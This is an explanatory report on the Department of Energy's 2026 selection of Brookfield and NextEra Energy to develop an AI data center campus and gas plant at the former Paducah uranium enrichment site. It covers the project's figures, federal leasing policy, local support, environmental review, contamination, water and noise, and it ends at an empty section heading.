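# The Department of Energy's Selection of Brookfield to Develop the Paducah AI Data Campus

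## The Paducah site and the July 2026 announcement

On 29 July 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced a plan to turn part of a closed uranium enrichment plant near Paducah, Kentucky, into a campus of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). The DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names the investment firm Brookfield as developer and operator of the campus, and the power company NextEra Energy as builder and owner of the gas plant and batteries meant to supply it. The campus would draw up to 1.8 gigawatts (GW), or 1,800 megawatts (MW), of electricity. That is enough for about 1.35 million homes, by the industry rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) that one gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes.

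DOE selected these companies in July but did not announce a signed lease. The selection determines whom the department will negotiate with, and a lease follows only if the two sides agree on terms. Brookfield's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus*, the joint press release that NextEra Energy (2026) also published on 29 July, described the project as "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation", meaning that the parties still had to write and sign the final contracts, including the lease. DOE left that condition out of its own announcement. The only outstanding step it mentioned was approval of the power service agreement by the Kentucky Public Service Commission (PSC), the state's utility regulator.

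In first-day coverage, Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reported that the hub "will be built" at the site. The project's status was closer to that of a similar one at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, for which DOE had picked the contractor Amentum earlier in July to negotiate a lease, as ABC News reported. At Paducah, DOE has signed a lease with another company, General Matter, a startup that wants to enrich uranium on 100 acres of the old plant's land. The department announced that lease in *Energy Department Turns Liabilities Into Assets* (2025). As of early December 2026, no announcement of a signed lease with Brookfield is known.

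### The old enrichment plant

The Paducah site is a federal reservation of about 3,550 acres in McCracken County, at the western end of Kentucky. The government built a plant there in the early 1950s to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, and it later made fuel for power reactors. The plant shut down in 2013. The site had been home to uranium enrichment for more than 60 years, according to Kentucky Living's *Storied site gains modern mission*.

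Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, but weapons and most reactors need a larger share of the lighter uranium-235. A gaseous diffusion plant raises that share by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each barrier makes only a tiny difference, so the plant needs a very long chain of them and an enormous amount of electricity to drive the pumps.

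Those pumps account for much of what makes the site attractive now. They needed heavy power lines to run and water to carry away their heat. Engineers designed the plant to use 30 million gallons of water a day, which an on-site treatment works drew from the Ohio River. That water system is still there, according to Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The government also kept a wide margin of land around the plant. DOE lists transmission capacity, water, fiber-optic connections and available land among the site's advantages, and the companies argue that these will let them start work much sooner. The old power lines are evidently not enough, though, since DOE also lists transmission upgrades among NextEra's tasks.

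The partners expect the campus and the gas plant together to use less than five million gallons of water a day, under a fifth of what the old plant could take. Greater Paducah Economic Development's *Paducah American Energy Hub Announcement* (2026) misstates the reduction as "20% less water" than the old design, which would mean using 24 million gallons a day. The announcement also gives the figure of under five million, so the error is in the percentage.

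Cleanup of the site will continue around any new building. The Environmental Protection Agency put Paducah on the Superfund list, the federal priority list of contaminated places, in 1994 (Niemeyer, 2026, *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah’s former nuclear plant*). DOE does not expect to finish the cleanup until 2065. The campus's neighbors would include General Matter and a second startup, Global Laser Enrichment, which plans to spend almost $1.8 billion on a plant near the site that would re-enrich leftover uranium with lasers.

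DOE is pursuing the project under American Energy Hubs, its initiative to use former nuclear sites for energy, computing and manufacturing. In March 2026 the department had already announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, the site of another gaseous diffusion plant.

### The five partners

Brookfield is an investment manager headquartered in New York. It invests for institutions and individuals, reports more than $1 trillion in assets under management, and owns and runs physical assets such as real estate, power plants and data centers. It is not known as a developer of AI models. At Paducah it would finance, build and operate the campus, but the computing inside would belong to others. The partners expect to host work for leading AI companies, though they named none in July.

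NextEra Energy, based in Florida, owns Florida Power & Light, which it describes as the country's largest electric utility. Another subsidiary, NextEra Energy Resources, would build and own the gas plant and the batteries.

Brookfield would get its electricity through two cooperatives, which are customer-owned utilities. Big Rivers Electric Corporation, which generates and transmits power for three local cooperatives across 22 counties of western Kentucky, would provide wholesale service. It belongs to MISO, which operates the regional grid and wholesale electricity market. Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative, one of those three local cooperatives, would provide retail service to the campus, as it already does for some 23,000 consumer-members.

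Big Rivers has 1,114 MW of capacity, including power it buys under contract, and supplies more than 120,000 homes, farms and businesses. The campus alone could use 1,800 MW. Big Rivers could not meet that demand with its existing capacity, which largely explains why the project includes a power plant. The shortfall also explains why the partners emphasize the Ratepayer Protection Pledge so heavily. Under that White House commitment, data centers are to pay for the power and grid equipment they need.

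The fifth partner, Paducah Power System, is the city's municipal utility and has about 22,500 customers. DOE calls it a "community partner", and the companies call it a "community supporter". Neither gives it a role in supplying the campus.

### The announced figures

DOE and the companies agree on the main quantities. The land areas and earliest operating dates in this table come from the project fact sheet that the partners published under the name Paducah American Energy Hub.

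| Part of the project | Builder | Size | Land | Earliest operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center campus | Brookfield | Up to 1.8 GW of utility capacity; over 1.2 GW of computing | 600 acres | 2028 |
| Gas plant | NextEra Energy | Up to 2 GW | 200 acres | 2032 |
| Batteries | NextEra Energy | Up to 2.6 GW | 300 acres | 2028 |

The campus has two power figures, one for utility capacity and one for computing capacity. The companies did not define either term in their release, but utility capacity ordinarily means the most power that the grid connection can deliver to the whole campus, and computing capacity means the part that reaches the computers. Cooling, conversion losses and spare margin usually account for the difference.

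The companies also cite up to 4.6 GW of "dedicated generation resources", a figure that combines the gas plant and the batteries. Batteries store electricity rather than generate it, so the plan includes only 2 GW of new generation, 0.2 GW more than the campus could draw. The batteries' rating in gigawatts measures how fast they can release electricity. How long they could sustain that rate depends on their capacity in gigawatt-hours, which neither DOE nor the companies gave in July.

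DOE expects construction to finish in 2031, while the companies describe a campus "fully constructed in 2032". They may be referring to different milestones, since a power plant needs months of testing between the end of construction and the start of commercial operation, but nobody has explained the difference. According to the fact sheet, the first computers and the batteries could start up in 2028, and the gas plant could follow up to four years later.

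The acreage is also unclear. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026) puts the leased land at approximately 785 acres, a little over a fifth of the reservation, but the three parts of the project in the fact sheet add up to 1,100 acres. If both figures are correct, at least 300 acres of the project would have to lie outside the lease. That fits with the partners' statements elsewhere that the data center would stand on the old plant's site and the power equipment "nearby", in places they have yet to settle.

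Everyone uses the same estimate of about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. DOE later added the two together in the title of a video post, *$100B Paducah Investment to Create Energy Infrastructure, 8,600 Jobs* (2026). The sum is misleading because the construction jobs, more than nine in ten of the total, would end when the building work does. The $100 billion in the title is the partners' figure for private investment in the project.

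### Timeline

- **April 2025:** DOE lists 16 federal sites, Paducah among them, where it might invite companies to build data centers.
- **July 2025:** DOE narrows the list to four: Paducah, Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee and the Savannah River Site.
- **5 August 2025:** DOE announces its signed lease with General Matter at Paducah.
- **November 2025:** DOE issues a Request for Offer (RFO), its published invitation to companies to propose leasing land at Paducah for AI data centers and power generation.
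- **December 2025:** More than 100 companies and individuals attend a DOE session on the plans, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Paducah data center presentation attracts big crowd* (2026).
- **30 January 2026:** Offers fall due, a deadline that appears in the American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah*.
- **March 2026:** DOE announces the Portsmouth project in Ohio.
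- **29 July 2026:** DOE and the companies announce the selection of Brookfield and NextEra Energy.
- **31 July 2026:** Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, complains of having been left out of the loop, as reported by James (2026), in *Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project*.
- **4 August 2026:** DOE publishes the figure of 785 leased acres.
- **25 August 2026:** DOE posts its video about the project.
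- **21 October 2026:** NextEra Energy's chief executive, John Ketchum, tells investors that the company has definitive agreements for three federally backed energy hubs.

The October statement does not show that NextEra has an agreement for Paducah, though it could be read that way. Penrod (2026), in *NextEra Energy secures $5.7B to support federal energy 'hub' projects*, reported that two of the three hubs are in Texas and Pennsylvania and have backing from the Japanese government and the US Department of Commerce, so NextEra's term "federal hub" covers much more than DOE's American Energy Hubs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NextEra Energy Q3 2026* (2026) places all three in Texas and Pennsylvania, which would rule out Paducah, but it is a brief earnings summary and too thin to settle where the third is. Even if the third agreement were for Paducah, it would commit NextEra to building power equipment,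 and Brookfield would still need its own lease.

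## The federal case for leasing nuclear sites to AI developers

The Department of Energy (DOE) and its supporters present the Paducah project primarily as a matter of national security. In *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project", a reference to the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

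The argument for leasing is that AI needs data centers, data centers need power, and China has been building power plants and lines far faster than the United States. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says American energy capacity has been stagnant for half a century while China has expanded its grid quickly. The plan is wrong about American electricity, since US power plants generated more than twice as much in 2005 as in 1975 and output flattened only afterward. But the comparison with China is sound, because China now generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. If AI companies build wherever they can get power, a country that adds it slowly will lose some of them, and 2 GW of new gas generation at Paducah would help the United States keep them.

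The national security benefit of a commercial campus is less clear. Brookfield would host AI companies, not the government. The law firm Perkins Coie noted in *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* that DOE did not ask to buy computing in any of its four 2025 solicitations. The benefit would come from having more computers on American soil and under American law. The White House also recommended in its action plan that the Defense Department negotiate priority access to commercial computing in an emergency. Such an agreement would give the government a firmer claim, but none is known for Paducah.

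Supporters also argue that the government should use what it already owns. The Paducah site has 19 miles of road and nine miles of railroad track, according to the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), and its waterworks are far larger than the cleanup requires. DOE will have to look after the site for decades whether or not anyone else uses it. Few businesses want land beside a Superfund cleanup, but data center developers have been seeking out sites that other industries avoid, according to Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. One group, for example, is converting an old coal plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania.

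DOE wanted leases "solely funded by the applicants" (*U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). The winning companies would pay to build, operate and eventually dismantle the project, so the government would risk little public money and get a working industrial site. Wider federal policy does not rule out subsidies, however. In July 2025 President Donald Trump told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data center projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

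### How the policy reached Paducah

In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Joe Biden signed an order to put data centers on federal land. Scientific American reported that the order would have required developers to pay the full cost of building, operating and maintaining the data centers. Trump revoked the order that July but kept the idea of using federal land.

When DOE sought developers, it cited as its reasons two orders that Trump had signed in his first week. In *Unleashing American Energy*, signed on 20 January 2025, he told agencies to look for rules that hold back domestic energy production and to speed up permits. Three days later, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025) and required an action plan within 180 days. Neither order dealt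 with data centers on federal land.

The Department of Energy (DOE) issued a request for information on 3 April 2025, a notice in which an agency asks for ideas without offering anything. It named 16 sites where it might host data centers. DOE asked developers, grid operators and the public which sites they favored, how they would power the data centers and what could go wrong. It wanted construction to start at some sites by the end of 2025 and the first computers to be running by the end of 2027.

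In that request, DOE said it expected to grant long-term leases or easements, and it raised the possibility that developers would pay all costs, including those for new transmission. Developers would probably also have to comply with state and local electricity rules. For Paducah, DOE listed a power system with a design capacity of up to 3 GW. It added that any development there "requires input" from the Paducah Area Community Reuse Organization and the Paducah Citizens Advisory Board.

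Much of the remaining policy was issued over two days in July 2025. On 23 July the White House published its action plan, which urged agencies with large land holdings to find sites for data centers and the power plants to run them. The plan's recommendations have no legal force of their own. On the same day Trump signed an order that bears more directly on Paducah, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

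That order directs DOE and the Interior Department to offer sites to data center developers after consulting industry. It gives the departments no new power to lease land, so DOE has to rely on older laws. At Paducah, these include the Atomic Energy Act and the Hall Amendment, a 1993 provision that lets DOE lease property it no longer needs at sites it is closing or reconfiguring.

The order's larger effect is on permits. It covers any data center project that would add more than 100 MW of demand, and the Paducah campus could add 1,800 MW. The order directs agencies to look for "categorical exclusions" for these projects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. A categorical exclusion is a type of action that an agency may approve without a detailed study because it normally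 does little harm.

Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits by changing its rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Superfund law. The agency is to identify Superfund sites that developers could reuse and write guidance that shortens their environmental reviews. This part of the order fits DOE's list well, since seven of the 16 candidate sites are Superfund sites by Fierce Network's count. But the order did not itself exempt any project from any requirement, and agencies still have to act within existing law.

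DOE cut its list to four sites the next day, 24 July. In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), Wright called the four "uniquely positioned to host data centers as well as power generation". The announcement does not compare the 16 sites, so it does not explain why DOE chose Paducah over the 12 it dropped. Marshall (2025), in *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land*, connected the choice to the White House's call on agencies with large land holdings. The plan may have determined the date of the announcement, but DOE had been working on the list since April.

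DOE acted on the policy that autumn by offering land at Paducah through the RFO. The name American Energy Hubs came later. The Department of Energy's *Walsh Lays Out Vision for American Energy Hubs at Intergovernmental Meeting* (2026) describes how Tim Walsh, the assistant secretary who runs DOE's cleanup office, presented the initiative to state, tribal and local officials. DOE then released a video, *Announcing American Energy Hubs* (2026), on 24 July, five days before it announced the Paducah selection.

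By then the search for a Paducah developer was almost over, so the initiative looks more like a name for existing work than a new source of money or legal authority. It does change the emphasis. In April 2025 DOE's stated purpose was AI infrastructure, but its descriptions of the hubs give at least as much weight to affordable energy and advanced manufacturing.

### Why the cleanup office is in charge

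The Office of Environmental Management, whose job is to remove radioactive waste, leads the effort to recruit data center developers at Paducah because it manages the land. Its local branch, the Portsmouth/Paducah Project Office, oversees the demolition, the waste and the treatment of contaminated soil and groundwater. DOE chose lead offices on the same basis elsewhere. At the Savannah River Site, for instance, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, issued the solicitation.

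Walsh treats redevelopment as part of the cleanup mission. In DOE's announcement of the Paducah selection, he said that the hubs would help "fulfill our obligation to restore and revitalize communities". At the launch event, he linked the project to national security, affordable energy and economic opportunity. His office describes the approach as a way to "turn liabilities into assets", including in its account of the event.

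The government records the future cost of cleaning up its nuclear sites as a liability, which it can reduce by finishing sooner or spending less. A lease does neither by itself, but it could help indirectly if a tenant took over part of the cost of maintaining the site. The Department of Energy plans to charge tenants for the site services it provides, according to a procurement website's summary of the department's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. Demand for land might also persuade Congress to pay for a faster cleanup. Both effects are plausible, but Walsh gave no estimate of savings and no earlier completion date in his remarks on Paducah.

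Some of the officials who heard Walsh present the hubs in June seem to have had a related concern. According to DOE's own account, attendees stressed the importance of keeping a strong focus on the cleanup.

### Support in Kentucky

Local development officials wanted a data center at the site more than a year before DOE chose Brookfield. On 5 May 2025 Greg Grissom, board chair of Greater Paducah Economic Development, wrote to Wright in support of using the old plant. He cited the site's power infrastructure, the local workforce and the region's transport links, and promised good jobs and a contribution to national security. The Paducah Citizens Advisory Board, which advises DOE on the cleanup, endorsed the letter alongside more than 20 community organizations. The letter is attached to the board's *Recommendation No. 25-01* (2025), which contains the endorsement.

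The board also asked DOE for ample utilities at the site to serve data centers and related industries. It asked the department to consider "all avenues of baseline acceleration", meaning ways to finish the cleanup ahead of schedule so that more land could go to industry. The board was supporting the general idea of data centers at the site before any developer had come forward publicly, when nobody outside DOE and the industry could have known that the plan would involve a 2 GW gas plant.

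After the companies announced the project, local officials talked mostly about tax revenue. Greater Paducah Economic Development compared the $100 billion investment with the assessed value of all existing property in Paducah and McCracken County, which is about $7 billion. It also expects revenue from sales tax on the campus's electricity, and schools would be among the main beneficiaries. Craig Clymer, the county's judge-executive (its elected chief administrator), said the money would let the county "continue to reduce taxes while also increasing services". Paducah's mayor, George Bray, called the investment a "generational opportunity".

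The county's revenue depends on how much of the project it can tax, so any property tax the developer saves reduces that revenue. Federally owned land is generally exempt from local property tax. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Makes Move to Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* lists this as an attraction for developers, for whom "property tax payments are no longer a factor". However, private buildings and equipment on federal land can be taxable.

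Jobs are the other local reason, and they matter especially in a place that lost its main industrial employer in 2013. The cleanup employs about 1,400 workers, according to the same summary of the RFO. The campus and its power equipment would add 600 permanent jobs, which could outlast the cleanup.

Kentucky Republicans gave similar reasons. Representative Andy Barr, who pressed Wright to back the project, cited jobs, energy security and "lasting economic growth". Barr also said that state and local officials strongly supported the project, although Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, complained two days later that he had been left out.

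### Whether federal land is faster

The practical argument for using DOE land rather than private land is that data centers could be built there faster. In April 2025 DOE called its sites "uniquely positioned for rapid data center construction", partly because they already had energy infrastructure that could help new power plants get permits sooner.

Paducah saves a developer some work. The site has one landowner, so the developer doesn't have to assemble dozens of farms, and it has been in heavy industrial use since the 1950s, so the developer doesn't have to ask a county to rezone it. DOE has studied the ground and the water for decades. According to the summary of the RFO, the site already has a permit to take 30 million gallons of water a day from the Ohio River. It also lies outside the certified territory of any electric utility, so the developer did not have to begin with a particular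 supplier.

But federal ownership also adds steps. A developer on private land can often avoid NEPA if it needs no federal permit or funding. Leasing federal land is a federal decision, so NEPA applies, even if DOE can satisfy it with a short review. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) lists what DOE must weigh before it makes land available, including its own need for the property, the site's environmental condition and the interests of the local community and tribes. The paper concludes that building on federal land "might be more difficult and time-consuming" than the growth of data centers requires.

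Lawyers at Perkins Coie, the firm that analyzed the DOE solicitations, wrote that piece. The firm advises companies that might bid for such sites, so it has little reason to criticize them. In its earlier analysis, the firm found no sign of substantial exemptions from federal permitting in the solicitations, and warned that without them "aggressive construction timelines may become challenged". It also expected the lease negotiations to be complex.

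State rules also apply. The PSC must approve the power service agreement regardless of who owns the data center's land. A gas plant needs an air permit from Kentucky's environmental regulators, and discharging wastewater into a river or stream requires a permit too. The federal government can simplify some of the rules behind those permits, but the state still has to review the applications.

Connecting to the grid may take longest. Perkins Coie called interconnection and access to transmission the "largest potential vulnerabilities" for big new power plants, and it thought Paducah was better placed than most sites because of its existing equipment. DOE's figure of 3 GW seems to support that view, since it is well above the 1.8 GW the campus could draw.

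However, the 3 GW that the site's electrical system was built to handle is not available to a new customer today. The site now uses about 10 MW. According to the RFO summary, DOE told prospective bidders in a presentation that the site could easily go up to 82 MW and might offer a data center more than 500 MW. Even 500 MW is less than a third of what the full campus could use. The old connection could give Brookfield a head start on a first phase, but most of the campus would need new lines or new generation, as it would on private land.

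The dates so far show less of an advantage than DOE hoped for. Paducah is behind on all of DOE's 2025 targets for its sites in general.

| Step | DOE's target in 2025 | Paducah |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a developer | Possibly by the end of 2025 | July 2026 |
| Start construction | By the end of 2025 | No signed lease known in early December 2026 |
| Start operating | By the end of 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |

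The delay began before any state permit could have caused it. DOE did not issue the Paducah RFO until the autumn of 2025. Under its April target, construction should have been about to start on at least one site by then. DOE then took almost nine months to collect offers and announce its choice.

The 2028 date is tight but possible. DOE told bidders in the solicitations to expect six to 18 months of development for a data center, followed by one to two years of construction. Counting from the July selection, the first opening would come between January 2028 and January 2030. The partners' schedule is near the fast end of that range, and each month without a lease makes it harder to meet.

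DOE's choice of power source probably helped the schedule. In December 2025, the department was still describing Paducah as a three-phase project with advanced nuclear power (slides by Akers, 2025, *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors*). A new reactor would almost certainly have taken longer than a gas plant.

Even so, leasing from DOE does not shorten the long wait for large gas turbines that developers everywhere face. The gas plant at Paducah is not due to run until 2032. The utility Kentucky Power plans to have a gas plant operating by 2031 for the Muskie Data Campus in eastern Kentucky, which is not a DOE site, according to Tate (2026) in *Kentucky Power to ask state regulator to approve new gas plant*. Kentucky Power filed its plans with the PSC in mid-November, as Tate (2026) reported in *Kentucky Power files PSC request for infrastructure to serve proposed Eastern KY*.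 The two plants may differ in size, and either date could slip.

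## The case for more environmental review and more local say

Protect McCracken County, a residents' group that includes neighbors of the Paducah site, wants an independent environmental study of the data center and the planned uranium enrichment plants together because, as co-founder Erica Moore put it, "nobody's doing it". The group organized against the enrichment projects in the months before the July announcement, but Moore told Niemeyer that it does not oppose development in general. In May, before DOE had named a developer, she suggested to county officials that the enrichment startups share the cost of the study with any AI company that came to the site.

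The argument for a joint study is that the projects could affect each other. General Matter, for example, plans to store up to 3,500 full cylinders of uranium hexafluoride on its parcel, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Assessment for General Matter’s Site Preparation and Licensing Activities* (2026). If a cylinder leaks, the compound reacts with moisture in the air and forms hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas. DOE relies on studies from 2004 and 2020 to conclude that handling the cylinders would expose workers and the public to negligible radiation. Both studies predate the plan to bring roughly 8,000 construction workers to the area. The risk may still be small, but a study of the enrichment plant or the data center alone could easily miss it.

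### What is in the ground

Moore said the group's biggest concern was that all of this would happen on a Superfund site. For decades, workers at the plant cleaned equipment with trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent that can cause cancer, and some of it leaked into the ground. The groundwater also contains technetium-99, a long-lived radioactive substance that came in with uranium recycled from reactors. Some of the soil contains uranium, metals and PCBs, which are toxic oils once common in electrical equipment. In 1988 investigators found TCE and technetium-99 in private wells near the plant, and DOE began giving the affected neighbors another water supply.

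The cleanup is due to last until 2065, and DOE projects that it will cost about $17 billion, ABC News reported. Contractors still have to demolish buildings, take apart the machines that enriched the uranium, remove refrigerant and treat a large plume of contaminated groundwater. If the first computers start up in 2028, the campus will operate beside that work for 37 years.

Less is clear about the data center parcel, a 785-acre tract on the western side of the reservation. The contamination forms several plumes that begin under the old plant and move mostly north, toward the Ohio River. The smaller Southwest Plume lies on the plant's western side. DOE has monitored the groundwater for decades and should know whether any of the contamination reaches the parcel, but no published map appears to show both the plumes and the lease boundary. Such a map would cost little to produce and would answer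 one of the residents' most basic questions.

The parcel is probably cleaner than the old plant, whose buildings stand in a separate fenced area of about 615 acres. *Paducah data center solicitation issued by DOE* (Barber, 2025) reports that when DOE offered the land in November 2025, it was licensing much of it to Kentucky's wildlife agency for recreation. The licensed land was part of the West Kentucky Wildlife Management Area. By July 2026, DOE described the mostly forested land west of the plant's access road as "previously" licensed to the state and intended for industry. It is unclear when, or whether, the public lost access to the data center parcel.

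Much of the campus would replace woodland, which complicates the federal argument about reusing old industrial land. When Global Laser Enrichment wanted 665 acres of the same wildlife area for its plant, it paid for 1,043 acres in Fulton County, which the state wildlife agency accepted in exchange, according to Greater Paducah Economic Development's *Land Transfer Marks Major Step for McCracken County's Future*. Neither DOE nor Brookfield is known to have offered replacement land for the data center parcel.

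Contaminated groundwater nearby can make even clean land difficult to build on. Pumping lowers the water table around a well or a deep excavation, which can draw a plume toward it. Salley (2026), in *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*, reports that Ohio's environmental regulator gave a similar warning about the data center planned at Portsmouth, the Paducah plant's sister site. Salley writes for a small local outlet, and the geology at Paducah is different, so the warning is a reason to check for a problem in Kentucky rather than evidence of one. Taking water from the Ohio River would avoid supply wells, but builders might still have to pump groundwater out of deep foundations.

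A dispute over soil from General Matter's parcel has already tested local trust in DOE's assurances. The company moved soil to other properties in McCracken County, and residents asked whether it was contaminated. A DOE office told Craig Clymer, the county judge-executive, that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had confirmed that the soil "meets risk standards". *New concerns, questions over soil transfer at DOE Paducah Site* (Faulkner, Watkins and Lionberger, 2026) reports that an unnamed source then gave a local television station dozens of EPA documents and questioned whether the soil met the standards for homes and recreation. The challenge does not prove that the soil was unsafe, but it helps explain why residents want a study by someone other than DOE or its tenants.

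### What DOE has reviewed so far

NEPA provides for three levels of review. An environmental impact statement is the most detailed. An environmental assessment is shorter, and an agency uses it to decide whether the effects are significant enough to need a full statement. The lightest is a categorical exclusion, which does not require a public comment period.

DOE used a categorical exclusion for the data center lease. It signed its *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) on 4 May, twelve weeks before it announced Brookfield's selection. The form applies an exclusion for property transfers to the lease of the 785 acres DOE calls Parcel B. DOE did not mention a data center or a gas plant in its description of the action.

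DOE's rules have long limited that exclusion to transfers where the land's foreseeable uses would not release dangerous substances or significantly change its environmental impacts. By May, DOE had spent six months seeking a data center developer for this land, so it could foresee the use. A campus drawing up to 1.8 GW seems like a significant change for a mostly wooded tract. This is the strongest legal argument for more review, although no court is known to have considered it.

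The official who signed the form also certified that DOE had not "segmented" the proposal, which means dividing a large project into pieces that each look minor enough to escape a full study. DOE could reply that a lease does not disturb any land and that it can review construction later, once there is a design. That order is reasonable if the later review happens before anyone clears the site and while DOE can still change or refuse the plan.

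The Department of Energy (DOE) has been reviewing the Paducah land parcel by parcel. DOE's *CX-270990* (2025) covers General Matter's lease, and its *CX-270955* (2026) covers another 188 acres. Together with the data center parcel, these categorical exclusions cover leases on about 1,070 acres, or 30% of the reservation.

| Land | Decision | Type of review | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and facilities across the site | Transfer to private owners or tenants | Environmental assessment | 2015 |
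| Parcel A, 100 acres (General Matter) | Lease | Categorical exclusion | July 2025 |
| Parcel C, 188 acres | Lease | Categorical exclusion | April 2026 |
| Parcel B, 785 acres (data center) | Lease | Categorical exclusion | May 2026 |
| Parcel A | Site preparation and uranium storage pad | Environmental assessment | August 2026 |

A later review can come after the site has already been altered, as it did for General Matter. DOE used further exclusions to let the company clear about 70 acres of vegetation and grade the land, and only then completed an environmental assessment of the next stage. The assessment concluded in August with a finding of no significant impact (the Department of Energy's *DOE/EA-2327* (2026)). By then the "no action" alternative, which is supposed to describe what happens if the project does not go ahead, already included a cleared and graded site.

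General Matter prepared that assessment itself, with help from the contractor Leidos, and DOE directed and independently evaluated the work. This arrangement is legal and common, but it does not produce the independent study that Moore's group wants. The assessment's section on other foreseeable projects is at most about a page long. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission will conduct its own review before it licenses the enrichment plant, but a data center needs no such federal license.

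DOE can also cite its 2015 assessment, which considered heavy industry on the site and found that most effects would be small, but that assessment is eleven years old and predates any plan for a data center campus and a 2 GW gas plant. DOE is not known to have begun or published an environmental assessment or impact statement for the campus. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* predicted that developers on federal sites would "probably face fewer environmental hurdles", and so far that is true of the Paducah lease.

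The residents' request for a single study has a weaker legal basis than their objection to the exclusion. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. DOE could argue that the enrichment plants are separate from the data center, but that argument would be harder to make about the gas plant, which exists to power the campus. If NextEra builds the gas plant on private land nearby, though, DOE might have no decision to make about it and therefore no duty under NEPA to study it on its own.

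### The checks under Superfund law

The Superfund law does not prevent DOE from leasing the land before the cleanup ends. When the government sells contaminated property, it generally has to promise in the deed that it has completed the necessary cleanup. That requirement does not apply to leases.

The Hall Amendment separately requires DOE to consult the EPA on whether a lease at a Superfund site is consistent with safety and the protection of health and the environment, and to ask for the EPA's agreement. If the EPA does not respond within 60 days, DOE may go ahead. Neither agency is known to have published a decision on the data center parcel.

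DOE also prepares an environmental baseline survey, which records the condition of land before someone else takes it over. The survey draws on old records, inspections, interviews and samples, and it can later help settle whether a tenant or the old plant caused a problem. West Kentucky Star's *Reindustrialization of the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* reports that the EPA and Kentucky approved one for a different parcel of 188 acres. In a letter to regulators about another survey at the site, April Ladd, a DOE manager at the Portsmouth/Paducah Project Office, asked for an "expeditious review and acceptance". No completed survey of the 785 acres is known. If one exists, DOE could answer several of the residents' questions by publishing it.

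A full impact statement would probably cost millions of dollars, which is very little for a $100 billion project. The delay would matter more to the partners. Congress set a general limit of two years for such statements in 2023, so one begun in December 2026 could last until the end of 2028, the year the first computers are supposed to start. An environmental assessment has a one-year limit and would fit the schedule more easily. The partners could also avoid some delay by paying for an independent study while they negotiate the lease.

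### Water

The project would almost certainly use much more water than the site uses today. The partners expect to use under five million gallons a day, which looks modest beside the 30 million they cite for the old plant. But the 30 million was a design capacity, and the old plant no longer runs.

The Ohio River has enough water for the project, so a shortage is one of the weaker objections to it. The companies say the project would use less than a tenth of 1% of the river's flow, even at its historic low, and that the Olmsted Dam, finished in 2018, has raised the river's minimum level since the old plant operated.

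The data center would save water by using closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same liquid between the computers and equipment that releases their heat outside. Many older data centers evaporate water instead and have to keep replacing it. A closed loop needs a large initial fill and then only small additions, but its fans and chillers usually use more electricity and can make more noise.

The gas plant could use much more water than the data center. A modern combined-cycle plant, which uses waste heat from its gas turbines to make steam for extra power, typically evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour with ordinary cooling towers. At a full 2 GW, the plant would use almost 10 million gallons a day, twice the partners' figure for the whole project. They could stay below five million by cooling the steam with air, choosing turbines without a steam stage or running the plant well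 below full output. The first two options would make the plant less efficient, and the third would be difficult if the campus needs power around the clock. NextEra has not said publicly which option it plans to use.

In their fact sheet, Paducah American Energy Hub, the companies promised that NextEra would complete a detailed analysis to find a suitable water supply. They also expect regulators to review the project before approving any water for it. The analysis would also need to cover how much water the project returns to the river, how warm that water is and what it contains. The partners have not yet published any of this.

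### Noise

The companies said in the same fact sheet that they would model the data center's sound before construction, test it afterward and monitor it during operation "to ensure compliance with local noise ordinances". NextEra promised a separate noise assessment for the gas plant. But neither McCracken County nor Kentucky has a numerical limit on community noise, according to DOE's assessment of the General Matter project. Residents therefore cannot tell from a promise to obey local ordinances how loud the campus could be.

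For General Matter, DOE used an EPA guideline of 55 decibels outdoors, averaged over 24 hours with extra weight for nighttime noise. Normal speech is about 60 decibels. Brief measurements in August 2024 at two places on nearby Woodville Road were already 60 and 61 decibels on that scale, because of traffic and an electrical substation. Quiet rural areas are usually closer to 45. The county could still write a numerical limit into an ordinance, or the companies could accept one in a contract. Either would protect residents better than the present promise, particularly at night, when cooling fans and gas turbines would keep running.

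### Who gets a say

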